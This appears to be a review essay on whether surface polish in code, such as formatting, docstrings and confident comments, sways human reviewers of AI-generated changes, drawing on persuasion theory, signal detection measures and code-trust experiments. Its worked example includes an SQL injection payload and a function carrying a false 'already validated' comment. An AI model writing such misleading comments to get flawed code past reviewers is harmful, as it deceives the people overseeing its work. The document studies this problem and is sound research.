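# Surface polish as a confound in how people judge machine-generated code

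## What surface polish is and how it can mislead a reviewer

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes into use. On most software projects, the author submits the change as a pull request, a proposal to alter the shared code, and a reviewer comments on it and then merges or rejects it. Reviewers look for errors and consider whether other people will be able to understand and alter the code later. Coding agents, AI systems that write and submit changes with little human help, now produce whole pull requests. Much of their code is neat, with consistent formatting, sensible names and plenty of comments, but neat code can still fail to work. Reviewers see the neatness first, and if it sways their verdict, the share of changes they approve is a poor measure of the share that are correct and a poor signal for training a model.

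### One flaw, two appearances

This short Python function looks up a user in a database:

```python
def f(c,u):
    q="SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '"+u+"'"
    return c.execute(q).fetchall()
```

The code builds a query in SQL, the language of most databases, by joining pieces of text, and the middle piece is whatever the visitor typed. Typing `alice` works. Typing `O'Brien` causes an error, because the apostrophe ends the name early. Typing `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row, so the visitor gets the id and email of everyone in the table. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, and the standard fix is to pass the name to the database separately from the query. The flaw is a realistic choice, since *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human-written and AI-generated code, lists injection among the things to check for in Python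 and Java.

Here is the function again, tidied up:

```python
def find_users_by_name(connection, username):
    """Return the id and email of every user with the given name.

    Args:
        connection: An open database connection.
        username: The name to look up.

    Returns:
        A list of (id, email) rows, empty if nobody matches.
    """
    # The username has already been validated, so it is safe to use here.
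    query = (
        "SELECT id, email "
        "FROM users "
        "WHERE name = '" + username + "'"
    )
    return connection.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Both versions send the database the same text for every input, so the tidy one also breaks on `O'Brien` and leaks the table to the same attacker.

The two versions differ only in *surface polish*, the features of code that can change without changing what it does when run, such as formatting, comments, names and tidy division into functions. *Correctness* is whether the code does what was asked, including on unusual inputs. *Reviewer approval* is a person's decision to accept, merge, prefer or rate highly a piece of code. Suppose a company tracks how often reviewers approve its model's code, and a new release starts writing code like the second version where the old one wrote code like the first. Approval may well go up. A manager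 who takes the rise for a drop in bugs would be misled by a *confound*, something that affects the measurement (approval) and that people can mistake for what they meant to measure (correctness).

The comment about validation counts as polish because deleting it changes nothing at run time. Unlike indentation, however, it makes a claim about the program, and the claim is false. A reviewer who accepts this claim makes a different mistake from one who takes neat layout as a sign of competence. Researchers who add both the false comment and neat layout at once cannot tell which one influenced the reviewers.

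### Polish as a reason to stop checking

The usual explanation of how appearance could make a reviewer less careful comes from research on persuasion. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) distinguished two ways people decide whether to believe a message. They can work through its arguments, which is systematic processing, or rely on an easily noticed cue and a rule of thumb, such as that experts are usually right or that long arguments are strong, which is heuristic processing. In a later chapter, Chaiken includes a message's surface and structural characteristics among these cues, and these are similar to polish in code.

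In her first experiment, undergraduates read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted students and then gave either two or six arguments for a proposal. Readers who expected to discuss that proposal at a later session were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's manner made no difference. Readers who expected to discuss something else agreed more with the administrator when he had praised students, and the number of arguments had no visible effect on them.

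Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explain the choice between the two modes as a balance between effort and confidence. People prefer the mode that takes less effort, but they also want a certain level of confidence in their judgement, called the sufficiency threshold. If cues alone get them there, they stop. If not, and they have the time and knowledge, they start reading properly. In code review, a docstring and a reassuring comment raise the reviewer's confidence to the threshold within seconds, so the reviewer only glances at the line that joins the strings. The theory predicts that this should happen most under time pressure, in an unfamiliar part of the program, or when the decision seems unimportant.

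Careful reading only partly protects reviewers from being misled by polish. Chaiken and Ledgerwood recount a 1994 study in which people read about a new answering machine in text attributed to either the magazine *Consumer Reports* or a shop's promotional pamphlet. When the decision mattered to the readers and the arguments were plainly strong or plainly weak, a misleading source did not sway them. When the arguments were mixed, the same motivated readers thought more favourably about the machine if the source was credible, so the cue had biased their careful thinking. Much code is similarly ambiguous. Whether the lookup function is dangerous depends partly on what happens to the name before it reaches the function. A reviewer who has read that comment may look for code that validates the name and be easily satisfied with what turns up.

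Gene Alarcon and Tyler Ryan applied the theory to software in *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Computer Code*. Alarcon also used it in experiments that varied the readability, organisation and source of code to test how far professional programmers trusted it. The transfer is plausible, but a reader can run a program, unlike an argument about university policy. People who cite the transfer also tend to leave out a hypothesis described in *The Influence of Personality on Code Reuse* (Ryan, Walter and colleagues, 2019), that programmers work by "selecting out", dropping code that looks too hard to follow. On that account, programmers reject untidy code quickly and keep tidy code long enough to read it. The theory therefore allows polish to either shorten or lengthen a review, and only experiments can show which happens more.

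Working programmers mostly describe polish as shortening review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used engineering blogs and Reddit threads to build a causal theory of review. They propose that "surface plausibility", their term for code that reads as clean and idiomatic, makes review less thorough, so reviewers catch fewer problems. They also propose that scepticism towards AI code can compensate for this. They offer both claims for others to test, and their material records what practitioners believe and argue, which may not match what practitioners do.

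A reviewer who knows that a machine wrote the code may also have automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system and check less for oneself. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, illustrates this with errors of commission (accepting a duplicated routine) and omission (overlooking a missing test). The bias affects experts as well as novices, and according to Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Computer-Science Students' Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code*, simple warnings and practice do not get rid of it. A study that compares "AI code" with "human code" can easily mix automation bias, which depends on who wrote the code, with the effect of polish, which depends on how the code looks.

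### Polish as a help in finding the flaw

Polish can also help a reviewer find the flaw in the two functions. In the bare version, the vulnerable string concatenation sits in the middle of a crowded line, between variables called `q` and `u`. In the tidy version, it ends a line of its own, next to a variable called `username`, so anyone who has heard of SQL injection has a better chance of spotting it. Good layout makes careful reading easier, so a reviewer with ten minutes can get through more of the code.

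Albayrak and Davenport (2010), in *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections*, found some evidence for this. They gave 88 first-year computing students about 100 lines of Java containing six functional defects. The code came in four versions: one clean, one with bad names, one with bad indentation and one with some of each. Students whose version had bad indentation found on average 0.56 fewer of the six defects, a drop of about a quarter. Bad naming alone made no clear difference. Students whose version had both problems did worst, finding 1.63 defects on average against 2.22 in the clean version, and raised the most false alarms.

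The evidence is modest. The students had never inspected code before, they were not assigned to groups fully at random, and the effect of indentation was barely statistically significant. Students with messy code also had the mess itself to report, which could have left them less time to find functional defects, although those with ten naming faults to report found as many functional defects as the group with clean code. More importantly, the experiment compared tidy code with broken layout, whereas the worry about AI-written code concerns competent but plain functions that are given a docstring and a confident comment. An aid to reading may matter much less for such functions.

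### Why polish used to be better evidence

Judging code by its appearance was reasonable when people wrote all of it. Tidiness took time and knowledge, and the programmers who spent that time had often also thought about edge cases such as apostrophes. Ryan and colleagues suggest that a reader might infer from badly grouped methods that several inconsistent and error-prone people have worked on the code, and from misused declarations that a novice wrote it. Haste and inexperience make code both ugly and wrong, so a reviewer who sees ugly code has some grounds to expect errors.

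Signalling theory, which is used in economics and sociology, explains how something visible can convey a quality that is hard to observe. A signal is most useful when it is hard to produce without having that quality. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI-written pull requests. It points out that generative AI makes some of the traditional signals easier to produce, so reviewers may no longer be able to infer an author's effort or understanding from the code alone.

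Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of correct human-written programs are tidy and 40% of flawed ones are. Finding a program tidy then doubles the odds that it is correct. Now suppose a model writes tidy code 98% of the time, whether or not the program works. Tidiness no longer changes the odds, and a reviewer who still doubles them is wrongly applying a habit learned from human code. Real models presumably fall somewhere between these cases, since a model that is good at layout may also be good at logic. Spinellis still gives a reason to expect tidiness to mislead reviewers. He argues that a human programmer makes mistakes that another person can often detect by thinking differently about the problem, whereas a language model assembles the most probable continuation, so its faulty code looks plausibly correct for the same reason that its sound code does.

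There is a further reason not to treat a liking for polish as a mere bias: part of polish is quality. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified the defects that reviewers had found in nine industrial and 23 student code reviews, more than 700 in all. Three quarters of them had no effect on the visible functioning of the software. They concerned how easy the code was to understand and modify. So a large part of what reviewers do is ask for better polish, and a team that will maintain a program for ten years is right to want it. Given two correct functions, choosing the tidy one is good judgement. The error begins when somebody reads that choice as evidence that the tidy function works. (The false comment is poor quality even by the maintainer's standard, since the next programmer may rely on it.)

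### Leniency and discrimination

To test whether polish misleads reviewers, researchers need programs they know to be flawed. The simplest measure is then the *false-acceptance rate*, the share of flawed code that reviewers accept, which some papers call the false positive rate or over-compliance. This rate is hard to interpret alone because it is 100% both for a reviewer who approves everything and for one who approves only the flawed programs.

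Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a reviewer tells correct programs from flawed ones and how lenient the reviewer is. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, present it as a tool for any task in which people must tell two kinds of thing apart. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use it to model how people check an AI's work. In this model, each program gives the reviewer an impression of soundness, which can be treated as a score. Correct programs tend to score higher than flawed ones, though the scores overlap considerably, and the reviewer accepts any program that scores above a certain threshold. The distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"), the reviewer's ability to tell them apart. The position of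 the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages is *c*, which is zero for an even-handed reviewer and negative for a lenient one.

Both come from two acceptance rates. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. If the impressions of correct and flawed programs are normally distributed with equal spread, then:

d′ = z(share of correct code accepted) − z(share of flawed code accepted)

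c = −½ × [z(share of correct code accepted) + z(share of flawed code accepted)]

Some papers treat a caught error as the success to count, and there the sign of c flips.

The figures in this table are invented. Each row shows how many of 100 correct and 100 flawed programs reviewers accept.

| Invented case | Correct accepted | Flawed accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 70 | 30 | 1.05 | 0 |
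| Polished code, reviewers more lenient | 80 | 42 | 1.04 | −0.32 |
| Polished code, flaws harder to see | 60 | 40 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Polished code, flaws easier to see | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |

For plain code, the z-values are 0.52 and −0.52, which gives a d′ of about 1.05 and a c of zero. When polish makes the reviewers more lenient, the z-values become 0.84 and −0.20. d′ is still about 1.05, but c falls to −0.32. The reviewers are no worse at telling good code from bad, but they accept neat-looking code more readily, whether it is good or flawed, and so approve twelve more flawed programs. Overall accuracy barely changes, with 140 of the 200 plain programs judged correctly and 138 of the 200 polished ones.

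When polish hides flaws, the false-acceptance rate is almost the same, 40 against 42, but the cause is different. Reviewers lose about half their ability to tell good code from flawed code, roughly as one would expect if polish made them read less. A stricter bar would help the lenient reviewers a good deal, but it would mostly make reviewers who cannot see the flaws reject more good code.

A shift in leniency also harms people who write plain code. In a queue that mixes plain and polished programs, the lenient reviewers reject 30 of every 100 correct plain programs but only 20 of every 100 correct polished ones. Chaiken likewise pointed out that relying too much on rules of thumb in general can lead people to wrongly reject things as well as wrongly accept them.

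However, leniency towards neat code is sometimes the right policy. If polished submissions to a project contain fewer flaws, a reviewer has good reason to accept them more readily. An experiment that assigns polish at random deliberately removes that reason, so a fall in c there reveals a habit. How much harm the habit does on a real project depends on how often the polished code submitted there is wrong.

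## Experiments that change how working code looks

Most experiments on the appearance of code use only programs that work. Researchers make a correct program tidier or messier without breaking it, then ask programmers whether they trust it, find it helpful or would use it. Polish changes their answers, but the measured effects are mostly modest, and one is in an unexpected direction.

### Layout, structure and a reputable source

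The longest series of these experiments comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Its researchers feared that programmers who distrust sound code waste time rewriting it and add bugs of their own, which is the opposite of the worry about AI-written code. In *Developing a Mechanism to Study Code Trustworthiness* (2017), Walter, Gamble and colleagues took 18 Java classes (self-contained units of a program), removed the comments, and made most of the classes less readable, less organised or both, while making sure that every class still compiled and did its job. To lower readability, they put capitals in the wrong places, misplaced braces, broke the indentation, and let lines run too long. To lower organisation, they scattered related methods, declared several variables on one line, nested blocks needlessly and handled errors badly. A class of medium quality usually had three to seven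 such faults, and a class of low quality had more.

Each class also had a label describing its source as "reputable" or "unknown". Programmers saw the code as an image with a short description of its purpose, rated its trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and chose whether they would use it exactly as written.

The readability faults affect only surface polish, but the organisation faults are mixed. Declaring two variables on one line is cosmetic, while code that catches errors and ignores them may behave differently when something goes wrong. The readability results are therefore better evidence about polish.

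After a pilot with 12 programmers, Alarcon and colleagues published two studies of professionals in 2017. In the first, programmers gave higher trust ratings to readable code and to code from a reputable source. The second, run online, largely repeated those results. Organisation had what the researchers called a nonlinear effect. According to Ryan and colleagues, who later reused the same code, programmers trusted poorly organised code more, even though they complained about its organisation in their written remarks. Their complaints about poor readability went with lower trust.

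Ryan's team showed the 18 classes to programmers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They recruited 127 people and kept 73, after dropping students, people with under three years' experience and anyone who gave every class the same rating. The table shows how often programmers in the pilot and in this experiment were willing to use the code. The pilot percentages are calculated from the published counts, and the others are estimates from the team's statistical model.

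| Feature of the code | 12 programmers in the pilot | 73 programmers online |
|---|---|---|
| High readability | 78% | 90% |
| Medium readability | 63% | 85% |
| Low readability | 58% | 84% |
| High organisation | 54% | 81% |
| Medium organisation | 72% | 88% |
| Low organisation | 72% | 89% |
| Reputable source | 74% | 90% |
| Unknown source | 58% | 83% |

In the larger experiment, good layout raised the reuse rate by six percentage points over poor layout (p = 0.012, so a gap this large would be rare if layout made no difference). The word "reputable" at the top of the page raised the rate by about the same amount, but good organisation lowered it by eight points.

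To explain the reversal, Walter and colleagues suggest that working programmers break the rules of organisation all the time to save effort, so very orderly code may look like the work of a novice trying to be careful. Ryan and colleagues think that disorganised code makes people read for longer and so discover that it is sound.

The particular programs used may also explain the result. The 18 classes covered every combination of two sources, three levels of readability and three levels of organisation, so each combination had only one program. The six highly organised programs may have differed from the other twelve in what they did or how hard they were to follow. One comparison in Ryan's data suggests that this matters. Of the 73 programmers, 66 would reuse the highly readable, highly organised class from an unknown source, but only 56 would reuse its counterpart from a reputable source,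 even though a reputable label went with more reuse overall. Some other difference between the two programs probably outweighed the label.

All three rounds used the same 18 classes, so the repeated result shows that different programmers react alike to those classes. It is weaker evidence that they would react the same way to good or bad layout in other code. The readability result has the same problem. Showing different people different versions of the same class would have removed this weakness.

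Ryan's participants also knew from the start that all the code compiled, and they agreed to reuse it 85% of the time, which left little room for layout to raise the figure. The researchers wondered whether some participants were paying attention. Their laboratory later looked into this in *Could you please pay attention?* (2021), in which Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues gave the same review task to 58 programmers in a laboratory and 158 on Mechanical Turk. The two groups' ratings of the code differed little, but the online group spent significantly less time reading it.

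### Does messy code get more attention or less?

Reading time matters because, according to the persuasion research described earlier, polish could either shorten or lengthen a review, and the Air Force results include evidence for both. In the 2017 work, programmers spent less time on code with poor readability and an unknown source, and trusted it less, which would make sense if they abandon unpromising code early. When the code was disorganised but came from a reputable source, they spent longer on it and came to trust it. The online study found no significant main effects on time, perhaps because online participants were hurrying anyway.

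In *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, Willis, Jessup and colleagues (2024) recorded programmers' eye movements during a similar Java review, again varying the code's source, readability and organisation. When the code contained faults, the programmers' eyes stopped on it more often and for longer. Incorrect capitalisation and misused declarations drew the most attention.

So programmers may abandon a messy program quickly when they feel free to, and work harder at it when they keep going. Neither result shows that programmers read tidy code carelessly. Fewer pauses on a tidy program could mean that the reader understood it easily or skimmed it. Attention to wrong capitals probably did little to improve the review, since a misplaced capital in a working program isn't evidence about its logic.

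### Comments in the code and comments at the top

Walter's team had removed all comments to study them separately. Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of commenting validity, placement, and style*, then changed only the comments. The laboratory's later papers report that the changes altered how long programmers spent on the code, and that poor comments lowered their trust in it and their willingness to reuse it. Since the code still worked, this shows that bad comments can count against good code. It doesn't show whether good comments make code more acceptable than no comments.

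Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, found no significant difference in how programmers judged code with and without comments. They paid 51 programmers, with eight years' experience on average, to judge five repairs to C programs. Each repair appeared as a *diff*, which sets the old code beside the new. Some participants saw code with comments in its headers and others saw it without. The source of the repairs also varied. Some participants judged repairs by "Bill", an experienced human programmer, and others judged repairs by GenProg, a program that fixes bugs by inserting, deleting and replacing statements until the code passes its tests.

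The source of a repair made a large difference. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the human repairs at 5.02 and GenProg's at 3.95. They would use 76% of the human repairs and 41% of GenProg's, although all the repairs passed their tests.

Some of that 35-point gap may be prejudice against machines, since participants said they would trust GenProg less than Bill before they had seen any repair by either. But the repairs also differed. GenProg's changes often look odd to a programmer, and participants made 81 critical remarks about how hard its repairs were to understand, against 53 about the human ones. An earlier experiment by the laboratory helps to separate the two influences. GenProg produced every repair in that experiment, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Trust in the supposed person fell once participants had seen the repairs, while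 trust in GenProg held steady. Participants seem to have been put off because they expected human work and the code did not look like it. Code from a current AI model usually does look like human work, so it would not provoke that reaction.

The finding that comments had no significant effect is less secure than it sounds, because the researchers dropped one of the five repairs from the analysis. Everyone who saw Bill's version of that repair without header comments would have used it, compared with about 35% of those who saw it with them. The researchers' reason was that the change was tiny and people probably judged it safe. That explains why everyone accepted the uncommented version, but hardly why so few accepted the commented one. The gap may be a fluke, since the groups had perhaps a dozen people each, but it was large and favored the uncommented code.

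### Commented answers and commented AI solutions

In two more recent experiments, people judged code more favorably when it had comments alongside it. For *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025), Figl, Kirchner and colleagues built an imitation of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Their 91 participants rated answers whose code had block comments (longer notes set apart from the code), inline comments (short notes among the lines) or no comments. They rated both kinds of commented code as significantly more helpful than uncommented code, and novices preferred block comments to inline ones.

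Figl's team also varied each answer's position on the page and the score that other users had supposedly given it. Neither had a significant effect. If participants had relied on the easiest cue, the score should have influenced them at least as much as the comments did, since it takes less effort to read. They may instead have valued the comments for what they explained. An answer that explains itself is more helpful, so rating it higher need not be a mistake.

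Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, measured what programmers did with AI-written code instead of asking their opinion of it. They recruited 251 people with JavaScript experience through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants, and excluded 78 who either left the full-screen window long enough to have looked for help elsewhere or submitted code that made no serious attempt at the problem. Of the remaining 173, nearly half worked in IT and about three in ten were students in related fields. Their median programming experience was three years.

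Each participant worked alone for up to ten minutes on one of five puzzles from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise. The researchers did this partly to make participants think, because people in early trials had often copied the AI's answer without understanding the question. Participants then saw a solution by the AI model GPT-4, with or without comments, and could copy it, borrow from it or ignore it while revising their own. The researchers had confirmed that all of GPT-4's solutions passed LeetCode's tests. They paid each participant £2.60 and promised a £1 bonus for good code, but gave everyone the bonus.

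To measure adoption, the researchers compared each participant's final code with GPT-4's. They counted identical lines as a share of the participant's code and as a share of GPT-4's. They made the same two comparisons with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of code, so it can detect copying even if someone has renamed the variables. All four measures ignored comments. The results were so closely related that the researchers used principal component analysis to combine them into a single similarity score.

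Participants who saw comments copied more of the code (coefficient 0.336, p = 0.027). Scores produced by this technique usually have a standard deviation of 1. If these scores do too, comments raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. The coefficient was 0.354 (p = 0.022) after the researchers controlled for age, gender and attitudes to AI code generators.

The paper describes its overall model, which combines comments, expertise and the interaction between them, as significant, but prints the p-value as 0.46, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The F statistic of 2.724 implies a p-value of about 0.046, so the printed figure is probably missing a zero. The corrected value is only just below the threshold, and the same F statistic implies that the model explains less than 5% of the variation in how much people copied.

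Li and colleagues had expected comments to matter less to experts, who can follow code without them. They found no sign of this, with an interaction between comments and expertise of −0.015 (p = 0.922). They conclude that comments increase adoption regardless of expertise, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The p-value implies a margin of error of about ±0.3, so someone one standard deviation more expert than average might have been hardly affected by the comments, or affected nearly twice as much as the average participant. The measure of expertise also relied on self-reports.

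A more serious doubt is whether the two versions of each solution differed only in their comments. The researchers asked GPT-4 separately for a version with "meaningful comments" and a version with none, rather than deleting the comments from a single solution, and two requests can produce two different programs. If the commented version for one puzzle happened to use the more obvious method, participants' code would resemble it more closely whatever they thought of the comments. With only five puzzles, one or two such cases could affect the result. The analysis also did not account for how much each person's first attempt already resembled the AI's code. Comments probably do encourage copying, but this experiment does not isolate their effect as well as it appears to.

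### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

One possible explanation for these results is that comments help people understand code, and people are more likely to use code they understand. Li and colleagues favour this explanation for novices and cite earlier experiments that support it. In one, by Kolodziej, readers understood commented snippets faster and answered more questions about them correctly. In another, Nurvitadhi and colleagues found that comments on individual methods improved people's understanding of Java programs, but comments describing a whole class made no significant difference.

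However, they also describe a 2016 experiment in which Börstler and Paech varied comment quality. Readers thought commented code was easier to read and understand than uncommented code, even when the comments were poor. So measured understanding depends at least partly on what a comment describes, while the feeling of understanding seems to rise when there is any comment at all. A reviewer who stops reading once they feel they understand the code would be most misled by a bad comment, such as the false one about validation in the database function.

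Poor comments are not rare, either. Figl and colleagues cite a study in which Jabrayilzade's team examined 899 inline comments from three open-source Java projects. The most common problems included comments that misdescribed the code and comments that merely restated it. Figl's team also cites research by Wiese and colleagues, who found that people consider code written in an expert style more elegant but do not necessarily understand it better than code in a novice style. Perceived readability and comprehension are therefore worth measuring separately, but most of the experiments on trust and adoption measured neither.

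### Why comments mattered in some experiments and not in another

The placement of the comments helps reconcile the null result from 2020 with the positive results from 2025. In the C experiment, the comments were in the headers and described the code as a whole. They were there before and after the repair, and neither Bill nor GenProg had written them. The page took participants straight to the few changed lines, which they could read without help, and the researchers admit that some people may never have looked at the headers. Li and Figl, by contrast, put comments in the code that people were deciding whether to use. Nurvitadhi's result fits this pattern, since a header comment is much closer to a comment on a class than to one on a method.

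Sample size is the other likely reason. In the 2020 experiment, about 25 people saw code with comments and 25 saw code without them. Based on the published test statistics, the two groups' trust ratings differed by an estimated 0.35 points on the seven-point scale, give or take roughly 0.7. Li found an effect of a third of a standard deviation, which would be around half a point on that scale. An experiment with this few people would miss an effect of that size more often than not.

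The 2025 experiments are the closer match for AI-written code, because a model usually writes comments along with the code and places many of them directly above the lines they describe. But reviewing a pull request also resembles the 2020 task, because the reviewer sees a diff and often concentrates on a few changed lines. None of these experiments combined the two by testing a diff in which the change comes with an explanation.

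### Accepting more working code

Li and colleagues advise the makers of AI coding tools to include comments so that programmers adopt more of the code. This is good advice for their own puzzles. Every solution was correct and participants had a financial reason to submit good code, so copying more was sensible. Li and colleagues list the error-free solutions as a limitation and suggest repeating the experiment with flawed ones.

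In the Air Force experiments, programmers turned down working code because of its layout, which is closer to a mistake. But they were asked whether they would use the code as written, and some may have refused because it would be hard to maintain.

These experiments used only working code, so they cannot show whether polish makes people accept bugs. That would require the false-acceptance rate, the share of flawed programs that people accept. In Ryan's experiment, acceptance of working code rose from 84% to 90% with good layout. Suppose the same programmers would accept 40% of flawed programs with poor layout (an invented figure). If they also accepted 40% with good layout, their ability to tell good code from bad, d′, would rise from 1.25 to 1.53. If they accepted 51%, d′ would stay about the same and they would only have become more lenient. If they accepted 60%, d′ would fall. An experiment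 that used only working code would find the same six-point increase in all three cases.

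## Experiments in which reviewers face flawed code

To find out which of those three cases holds, researchers would have to give reviewers both correct and flawed programs, each in a plain and a polished version, and count how many of each they accept. No such experiment has turned up, though one may exist. The closest one varied both comments and correctness, but its participants judged short checks attached to a program, not the program itself. Other researchers varied the layout or names in flawed code without including correct code for comparison, or varied something else, such as the code's complexity or supposed author.

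### Comments on right and wrong assertions

The closest experiment is by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition that should be true is false. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, a series of short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about what the function should return. Participants assumed the function was correct and decided whether the assertion described it correctly.

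Each of the 26 functions had one correct and one incorrect assertion. Either assertion could appear without a comment or with one of four kinds of plain-English comment. An exact comment matched the assertion, an under-specified one left out a condition, an over-specified one added a condition, and an incorrect one did both. So this experiment did cross comments, one ingredient of polish, with correctness.

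Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 0.62 and c was about −0.33, so they were poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned towards accepting. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

One function shows how a wrong assertion can look right. It takes two lists and returns the values that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. This is a shortened form of its incorrect assertion, where `ret` is the value that the function returned:

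```python
assert ret == sorted(v for v in l1 if v in l2)
```

The line appears to restate what the function should do. But if the first list is `[1, 1, 2]` and the second is `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, and the assertion raises an error because it expects `[1, 1]`. Nine in ten participants accepted this incorrect assertion. For a function about matching parentheses, however, 82% caught the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one.

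Comments made no significant difference to accuracy, whether the assertion was correct or incorrect. So the most direct evidence available neither shows that comments raise the false-acceptance rate nor rules it out. The researchers analysed about 720 judgements. If these were spread evenly, about 72 concerned incorrect assertions without a comment and 290 concerned incorrect assertions with one. The margin of error on a difference between groups of those sizes is about 13 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point rise.

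Under-specified comments did some harm. Participants who saw them judged 54% of assertions correctly, little better than guessing, compared with 63% for those who saw no comment. They also did significantly worse than participants who saw exact comments (p = 0.037), but this evidence is weak because the researchers tested several kinds of comment without correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants who saw under-specified comments were also more confident than those who saw none (4.25 against 3.99, p = 0.005). This result is better supported, and it agrees with the earlier finding that even poor comments make code feel easier to understand.

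If the result holds up, it matters for AI-written code because under-specified comments are so common. For example, the docstring of the tidy database function correctly says that the function returns the id and email of every user with the given name, but omits how it builds the query, which is where the flaw is. A reader who checks the docstring against the function's purpose will find that they agree.

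The timings are evidence against the idea that comments make people stop reading early. Participants spent about 94 seconds on an assertion without a comment and 105 to 115 seconds on one with a comment. A 25-word comment takes perhaps seven seconds to read, so they probably spent some of the extra time comparing it with the code, as the researchers suggest. Still, participants who wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the error took 123. Those who missed the error may have stopped early, or people who notice an error may spend longer confirming it.

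Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmers first read the English description in the docstring or comment, then looked for confirmation in the code. This habit would give a misleading description much influence. In 12 cases they relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion was right or wrong, and were wrong in 7 of them.

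The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, but their age matters less here than in a test of what models can do, because the experiment measured how well people read. The larger limitation is that participants judged one-line statements about a function rather than deciding whether to merge a change. A pull request reviewer has more code to read, and no one asks them whether each line is correct.

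### Bug hunts in tidy and untidy code

Several experiments have varied the appearance of whole functions that contained bugs. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers’ Cognitive Load*, Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues took three Java methods of 30 to 40 lines from open-source projects and put a one-line bug into each. They then made three worse versions of each method, one with misleading names and comments, one with bad formatting and structure, and one with both. Twenty-five students looked for the bugs while wearing a headband that measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain, as an indicator of mental effort.

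| Version of the buggy method | Students who found the bug | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13 of 17 | 76% |
| Misleading names and comments | 10 of 15 | 67% |
| Bad formatting and structure | 11 of 19 | 58% |
| Both | 7 of 17 | 41% |

These results suggest that tidiness helps people find bugs, but the samples are small. Even the largest gap, between 76% and 41%, gives a p-value of about 0.08 on a standard test of the counts. The badly structured version also contained more code, including an additional parameter and extra variables, so some of its effect may have come from reviewers having more to read.

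The researchers left three tasks out of the analysis because the students seemed to be in a hurry and had not tried to understand the code. In two of the three, the student said the structure was off-putting, which fits the hypothesis, described earlier, that programmers drop code that looks too hard to follow. If the hypothesis is right, a reviewer who can reject a change is unlikely to accept a bug in ugly code. But when a student who has to find the bug gives up for the same reason, the experiment records it as poor performance.

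In one version, a misleading comment described a condition that the code did not implement, and six students said they had spent time searching for it without success. The misleading names and comments also increased mental effort significantly (p = 0.005), whereas bad formatting did not, although most students complained about it. The students could notice these contradictions because the misleading text and the code it described were both on the screen. The database function's comment that the username "has already been validated" describes code elsewhere, so nothing inside the function contradicts it.

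Albayrak and Davenport, whose students found fewer defects in badly indented Java, also counted false alarms. Students who reviewed code with both naming and indentation faults found the fewest real defects, yet they reported an average of 6.96 problems that did not exist, against 5.61 for students with clean code. Greater strictness or leniency would have moved both counts in the same direction, so the result suggests that the messy code made it harder to tell good lines from bad. The evidence is less clear for indentation faults alone, because those students reported fewer real defects and also fewer false ones.

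Good names seem to save time. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, found that programmers detected defects faster when names were words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. Schankin, Berger, Holt and colleagues, in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, found that developers located a logic error about 14% faster with longer, descriptive names than with shorter, vaguer ones, and jumped around less while reading. Only the more experienced developers benefited, and the advantage disappeared for syntax errors, which a reader can find without understanding the program.

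These findings apply to accurate names. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, recalls an experiment with Avidan in which some names from real software misled readers so badly that consecutive letters of the alphabet would have been better. The original programmers presumably did not intend this. If a model gave a function a fluent name that did not quite match what the function does, the name would mislead readers in the same way while making the function look tidier.

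### Complexity and the name on the change

A much larger experiment did measure the acceptance of both correct and incorrect code, but it varied complexity and labeled authorship instead of polish. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a suggested revision to it, which reviewers on platforms such as GitHub can do with a single click. The surrounding code was either simple or complex, the revision was labeled as written by a human or an AI, and the revision was either correct or incorrect.

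Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. Labelling revisions as AI or human had no statistically supported effect, and there was no statistical support for a larger effect of complexity on AI-labelled revisions than on human-labelled ones. Singh and colleagues had proposed that complexity tires reviewers and leaves them uncertain, so they rely on rules of thumb and the suggestion they are shown.

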